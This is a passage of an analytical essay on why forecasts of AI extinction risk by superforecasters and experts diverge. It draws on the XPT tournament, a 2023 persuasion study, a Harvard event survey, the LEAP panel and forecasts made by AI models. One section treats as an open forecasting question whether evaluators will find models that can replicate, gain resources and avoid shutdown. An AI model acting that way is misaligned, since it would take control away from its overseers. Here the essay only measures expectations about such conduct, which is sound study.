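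### Predicting other people's forecasts

The overestimation finding comes from the XPT's measure of intersubjective accuracy. On some questions, participants gave their own probability and then estimated what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

Someone can misjudge other people's opinions without having searched selectively for evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Peter McCluskey, an XPT participant who had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He was unprepared to argue with them. People can also reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what other informed people think, and anyone with an unusually high forecast who does this will overestimate other people's forecasts.

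People who predicted others well also tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares the most and least accurate fifths of each group. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that people with low estimates plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. This is one of Clancy's reasons for giving about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts.

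But people near the median may find it easier to predict. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and everyone guesses a figure halfway between the median and their own estimate. Someone at 0.1% guesses 0.55% and misses by 0.45 points. Someone at 10% guesses 5.5% and misses by 4.5 points. Both give their own opinion the same weight, but if errors are measured in percentage points, the low forecaster looks ten times as accurate. Nobody below the median can miss by even one point this way, while people far above it can miss by dozens. The least accurate fifth would therefore consist mainly of high forecasters even if everyone understood each other's arguments equally well.

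This explains the least accurate fifth more easily than the most accurate one. The experts' median for extinction from any cause was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The experts who predicted best were at 1.1%, but they should have been near 6% if all that mattered was closeness to the middle of their own group. Perhaps they had absorbed both sides' arguments and found the superforecasters' better. Or perhaps they predicted well because they shared the superforecasters' opinion and worked alongside other experts, which would help them whichever group was right.

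Someone can predict other people's opinions perfectly without knowing the risk, just as a good pollster can predict what voters will say about a tax cut without knowing what it would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between doing well on the XPT's short-range questions and giving lower estimates of existential risk, which is evidence against low estimates being a mark of general forecasting skill. The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists found that those who predicted their colleagues' answers best also gave much lower forecasts, so the link between the two is probably real, but it is unclear whether it is a reason to trust the lower forecasts.

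Researchers could learn more from resolved questions, especially those most forecasters got wrong. If people with high intersubjective accuracy did better than others on those questions too, they would seem to understand the subject and not only the crowd's opinions about it.

### The same charge against the skeptics

Skeptics can look for confirmation too, and they have even less reason to fear embarrassment. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.1% will look right, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to judge the forecast. Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect. They earned their title partly by not overreacting to dramatic stories, so raising a forecast of AI extinction to 5% might feel like a lapse in discipline. Blake, a skeptic in the 2023 study, thought the concerned team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity", though in the XPT the superforecasters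 also spent the first team stage talking only to each other.

Clancy gives two reasons to suspect the experts more than the superforecasters. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may be especially likely to study them for a living, and experts don't necessarily get feedback that would correct their pessimism. Superforecasters who are too optimistic should find out when their forecasts fail, and Clancy sees no reason why such people would be drawn to forecasting tournaments or do well in them.

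A possible reason, though, is that feedback does little to correct overconfidence that rare events won't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 20 independent disasters whose true probability is 1%. There is an 82% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster gets excellent scores for estimates that were ten times too low. Years of feedback also didn't give superforecasters a clear advantage over experts in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

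Clancy's evidence of excessive pessimism comes from a question unrelated to AI. The third of XPT participants most worried about AI put the chance that asteroids, supervolcanoes or other natural causes would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. This 14-fold difference suggests that some people are generally more pessimistic. But it doesn't show that the experts are the biased ones, because experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability of extinction from natural causes. The pessimists may be spread across both groups. The difference also doesn't show which third is wrong, but this is one of the few catastrophe questions on which researchers could find out, because there is evidence on how often large impacts and eruptions occur.

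Experts' record on biological attacks slightly supports Clancy. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Clancy adds up the midpoints of their estimates to get 2.75 expected attacks, and only one appears to have happened. If 2.75 was right and attacks occurred independently, there was still about a 24% chance of one or none.

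### When trusted peers change their minds

Group loyalty might also explain whose opinions people will follow. In the 2023 study, each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These were superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The skeptics' second most informative question was officially about lethal technology, but a panel of superforecasters would decide the answer.

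If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts, and the other two would lower them. If the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI reached 5%, the skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish two ways in which peers could have this effect. People may conform because they defer to their group (normative influence), or they may treat a peer's change of mind as evidence (informational influence). For example, if careful people whose reasoning they trust have become much less worried by 2030, something surprising has probably come to light. Rosenberg and colleagues think informational influence is the more likely explanation, but they haven't tested it.

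The forecasts are mixed evidence on whether participants would merely copy the researchers. If researchers halved their estimates, a concerned participant at 25% who copied them would go to 12.5%. A move to the group's median of 6% is about twice as large in log-odds, which suggests that many participants imagined major good news behind the researchers' change of mind. But Riley, whose answers produced the concerned group's median score on this question, would have gone from 30% to 15%, exactly as a copier would. These were ten-minute forecasts, so Riley may just have picked a convenient number.

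Gus, a skeptic, wrote that whether to follow the alignment researchers "would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind", which is the right way to use peers as evidence. Yet Gus was willing to update on a rise in the superforecasters' median without knowing the reason for it. That difference could be defended, since it makes sense to question people less when their judgment has proved reliable, but loyalty to one's own group would also produce it.

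To separate the two, researchers need to vary what forecasters know and whether their peers can see their answers. Suppose several respected researchers become less worried after reading a paper. A forecaster who has already read it should learn little from their reaction beyond how other careful people interpret the paper, but someone who wants to stay in good standing with the group would still feel pressure to follow. Organizers could therefore let a random half of the forecasters read the evidence behind a real shift in their peers' views, then tell everyone about the shift. They would also tell some forecasters in each half that their peers will see their revised answers. Larger revisions when peers could see them would suggest conformity. If forecasters stopped following their peers once they had the evidence, they were probably treating their peers' views as a source of information.

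Even sensible deference can keep two groups' forecasts apart. If every skeptic waits for other skeptics to become worried before taking an argument seriously, each sees that the others haven't changed their minds and concludes that the argument is probably weak. Several of them may have private doubts that would persuade the others if they shared them.

### An audience with less at stake

People who haven't publicly taken a side should find it easier to change their minds. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard on March 11, 2026, before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, suggesting, for example, that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human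 writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people came, and 89 completed both anonymous surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that outsiders largely left AI companies alone. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

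| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. The expert row is very weak evidence because it reflects two people lowering their estimates. The increase among people with little familiarity is more convincing, although it could come from just nine people each moving up one range.

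The newcomers' average change was 12 percentage points in about an hour, while the skeptics' median moved 0.02 points over eight weeks in 2023. Most of this difference comes from where people started. If the newcomers began near the audience's average of 50%, they responded as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The same evidence would move a skeptic from 0.1% to 0.16%. The skeptics' median reached 0.12%, so they did respond less than the newcomers, but the gap is far smaller than the 600-fold difference in percentage points.

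People who already know an argument have no reason to update when they hear it again, even if they are open-minded, so their failure to update doesn't necessarily show commitment to a view. But if the arguments had a lasting effect, people who knew them well should have arrived more worried than newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and estimates before the event. People who read more may also meet good counterarguments, or the effect of a persuasive event may fade. Some newcomers may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A second survey a few months later would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

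Professional identity could explain why experts resist persuasion, but the evidence is thin. Eight of the ten self-described experts at Harvard kept the same answer, perhaps because they had already heard the arguments. In 2023, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, although many of them worked on AI safety and might have been expected to defend the importance of their field. But three of them credited growing attention to AI risk, which is good news that someone who has spent years warning about AI can accept without admitting a mistake.

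Team structure doesn't explain much either. The XPT kept superforecasters and experts in separate teams for months, while the 2023 study paired opponents on calls from early on, and forecasts moved little in either. Both studies, however, divided people into recognizable sides, which the Harvard event did not. Researchers could test whether this matters by recruiting people with no firm view and having a random half defend a forecast alongside like-minded teammates before everyone hears the opposing case.

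How participants were selected probably matters more. The Harvard audience chose to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of the respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate was 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question without assuming that companies would be left alone. Most of those who changed their estimates moved closer to a speaker the audience already largely agreed with. The organizers of the 2023 study, by contrast, picked its skeptics because they disagreed. But selection for disagreement can't explain why the superforecasters' median in the XPT moved away from the experts', since nobody chose the superforecasters for their views on AI.

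## Whether later events have moved the two sides closer

Argument changed few forecasts in 2022 and 2023. Forecasters have since had several more years of evidence, and AI has improved faster than most of them expected. If the two sides disagreed mainly about the speed of progress, their estimates should be closer by now.

### How the first forecasts turned out

On the 38 XPT questions with known answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

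Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
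| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly the result favors the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be their product, about 65. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The groups' average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, give a ratio of only 2.5.

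An observer who gave equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction would start at 1.7%. If the observer also expected whichever group was right about progress to be right about extinction, a ratio of 2.5 in the experts' favor would raise the estimate to 2.3%, and even a ratio of 65 would raise it only to 3%.

That second assumption is doubtful because the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' short-range accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-range risk. This is weak evidence, though, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone who forecasts hydrogen prices well may have no special insight into language models.

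The climate questions suggest another reason why the experts did better on AI: specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields. This brought them closer to the truth on AI but took them further from it on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

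Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one based on nothing changing and the other on the current trend continuing. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. Forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting little change, so the questions are a poor test of who would notice something unprecedented coming.

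More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine.

### More recent forecasts of AI progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

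The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. That summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem during the year at only 5%.

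Todd has a stake in the comparison, since he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also scores his own forecasts as too slow. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did better. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So "almost everyone" is a little strong, but superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts did in both Todd's comparison and the XPT.

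### Why faster progress need not alarm a skeptic

The skeptics in the 2023 study had said beforehand that many advances in AI would hardly change their estimates. In the conditional forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected, the skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not AI could reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030. It was also 0.12% if AI solved a famous mathematical problem, and 0.10% if it didn't.

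These answers make sense given the skeptics' other forecasts. They gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so its arrival wouldn't contradict their views. Their low estimates rested more on doubts that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to. A skeptic who has watched AI solve open problems and still puts the risk at 0.1% may therefore be consistent.

But some skeptics also gave low estimates because they expected AI to take centuries to become dominant. Suppose a skeptic gave AI a 10% chance of becoming dominant before 2100, and a 1% chance of wiping out humanity if it did. The overall risk is 0.1%. If recent progress raised the first probability to 50%, the risk should rise fivefold to 0.5%, which is still far below the concerned group's 20%. Anyone who relied on slow progress and hasn't changed their estimate at all should explain why.

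### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

Most of the 37 questions in the 2023 study are about what will happen by 2030, so few can have a final answer yet. The table shows the current status of some of them and each group's median probability of a yes.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Apparently met |
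| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Disputed |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Open |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Open |
| US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | Open, but looks unlikely |
| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | Open |
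| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | Open until a survey in 2030 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | Open |

The condition in the mathematics question seems to have been met, although the rules leave the formal decision to researchers at Open Philanthropy. Unusually, the skeptics had thought a yes more likely than the concerned group did. The question was also a poor crux because the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe would differ little between the two outcomes, at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no. A yes should therefore reassure them slightly, if their ten-minute forecasts are reliable.

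The growth question was never a strong crux either. If the US economy grew by 2.5% a year for the first three years, it would have to grow by more than 5% a year for the next four to reach the required average.

#### Whether AI has matched superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he wrote that they couldn't compete. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* is more skeptical. It reports superforecasters' objections that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, that many questions depend on plentiful data, and that AI developers can make several attempts.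 Both sources have a commercial interest, since de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a near tie in a separate contest between people and AI. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

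The 2023 question already addressed one of Good Judgment's objections. It calls for 100 forecasts in 2030, half about subjects with long data series, such as oil prices, and half about subjects without them, such as a mayoral election in a small town. A yes answer would raise the median skeptic's probability of catastrophe only to 0.2%.

#### The evaluators' question

The study's most promising crux appears to be unresolved. The crux is whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown. A model must have all three abilities, and the evaluators must demonstrate them in real conditions or a close simulation. Each evaluator sets its own standard for success. If evaluators disagree, a panel will try to determine what most of them believe.

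In May 2026, METR reported another measurement of autonomy. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. This is relevant to whether a model could carry out a long plan, but not to whether it could keep running when people tried to switch it off.

Some forecasts should have changed as time passed, even without an answer to the question. Yael, the concerned member of the study's median pair, put the chance of a yes at 31.5%. If a yes was equally likely in every year, three and a half years without one would lower the remaining chance to about 18%, and Yael's probability of catastrophe would fall from 22.9% to 21.4%. The probability given by Blake, the skeptic in the pair, would stay at about 0.2%. The real effect should be smaller, because anyone who expects AI to keep improving would expect a yes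 to come late in the period.

In a newer survey, a question's wording determined whether a later event counted. In mid-2026, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models.

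### What the new panel can tell us

Tracking whether opinions have changed requires repeated surveys, and the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly every month since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping what these groups believe about AI and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a typical sample of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

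The ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts' median probability that AI would cause one was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They also gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

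| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These experts' estimates for 2100 differ fivefold depending on the speed of progress. Many said faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. This fivefold difference contrasts sharply with the 2023 skeptics' answers about code and mathematics, but the rapid scenario is a much bigger change than either of those achievements.

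The panel's 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is lower than the XPT experts' 12%, but the difference can't show that experts have become less worried. The death threshold is about the same, but the respondents were different. The XPT figure came from AI specialists, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, while fewer than a quarter of the experts in LEAP's second survey were computer scientists. Economists and policy researchers might well have given 5% in 2022 too. The surveys also used different wording and formats.

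The institute's summary of the ninth survey doesn't give a superforecaster median for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show how large the gap now is. For a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% and experts 62%, so superforecasters are evidently not optimistic about every kind of AI risk. But the 2023 groups were also much closer on broad harms than on extinction, so this result doesn't imply that the disagreement about extinction has narrowed.

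The threshold for catastrophe matters at least as much as the choice of experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by 2030, but its definition requires about 800 million deaths, so both results could be right.

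### One question asked twice

In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists to predict how important AI would be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times.

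| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap halved in nine months because both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters moved further. This is real convergence among people who answered both surveys, and the organizers had not set up a debate between them. Events are the most likely cause, although some panelists may have read the first survey's published results.

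The groups also agree about timing. Both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In 2022 superforecasters were slower than experts to foresee AI progress, but their timelines are now, if anything, slightly shorter.

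But a more important technology isn't necessarily more dangerous. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Superforecasters could have raised their forecasts of AI's importance without raising their estimates of catastrophe. If so, the two groups now largely agree on how capable AI will become but still disagree about whether it will kill people on a huge scale.

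The AGI result also needs careful reading, because it is a forecast of what panelists will say. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report of an earlier LEAP question about scenarios, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked how panelists would answer in future, but the institute had presented the results as probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

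The participants in the XPT and the 2023 study don't seem to have published new group estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so it's unclear whether later events have narrowed their disagreement. Asking them again would take little effort and would show whether the concerned group or the skeptics had moved after three years of surprising developments in AI.

### Forecasts by AI models

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also collected forecasts from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly exercise in which each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

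The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares their medians with those of LEAP's experts for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a log-odds gap of 1.67. The median, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, implies that both of those were between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the forecasts are therefore roughly similar, while Opus 5's is at most a third of any of them, including the one from Fable 5.1, a model from the same company.

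Even if all four models had given 6%, their agreement would have been weak evidence that 6% was right. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes earlier forecasts by people, and the models may also find the same articles when they search. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters, by the formula for correlated forecasters. Nobody has published the true correlation, but the models seem to share at least one bias, since Alexander says that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year.

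Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. In the contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while the ten best bots scored only 0.26 below. The models' success on short-range questions doesn't validate their forecasts for 2100, and the same is true of superforecasters.

AI models could be more useful for studying persuasion. Researchers could ask a thousand fresh copies of a model for a forecast, show a random half of them the best opposing argument, and ask them all again. This would avoid dropout, fatigue and exposure to news between the two forecasts. The results would apply only to models, but they could help researchers choose which arguments to test on people.
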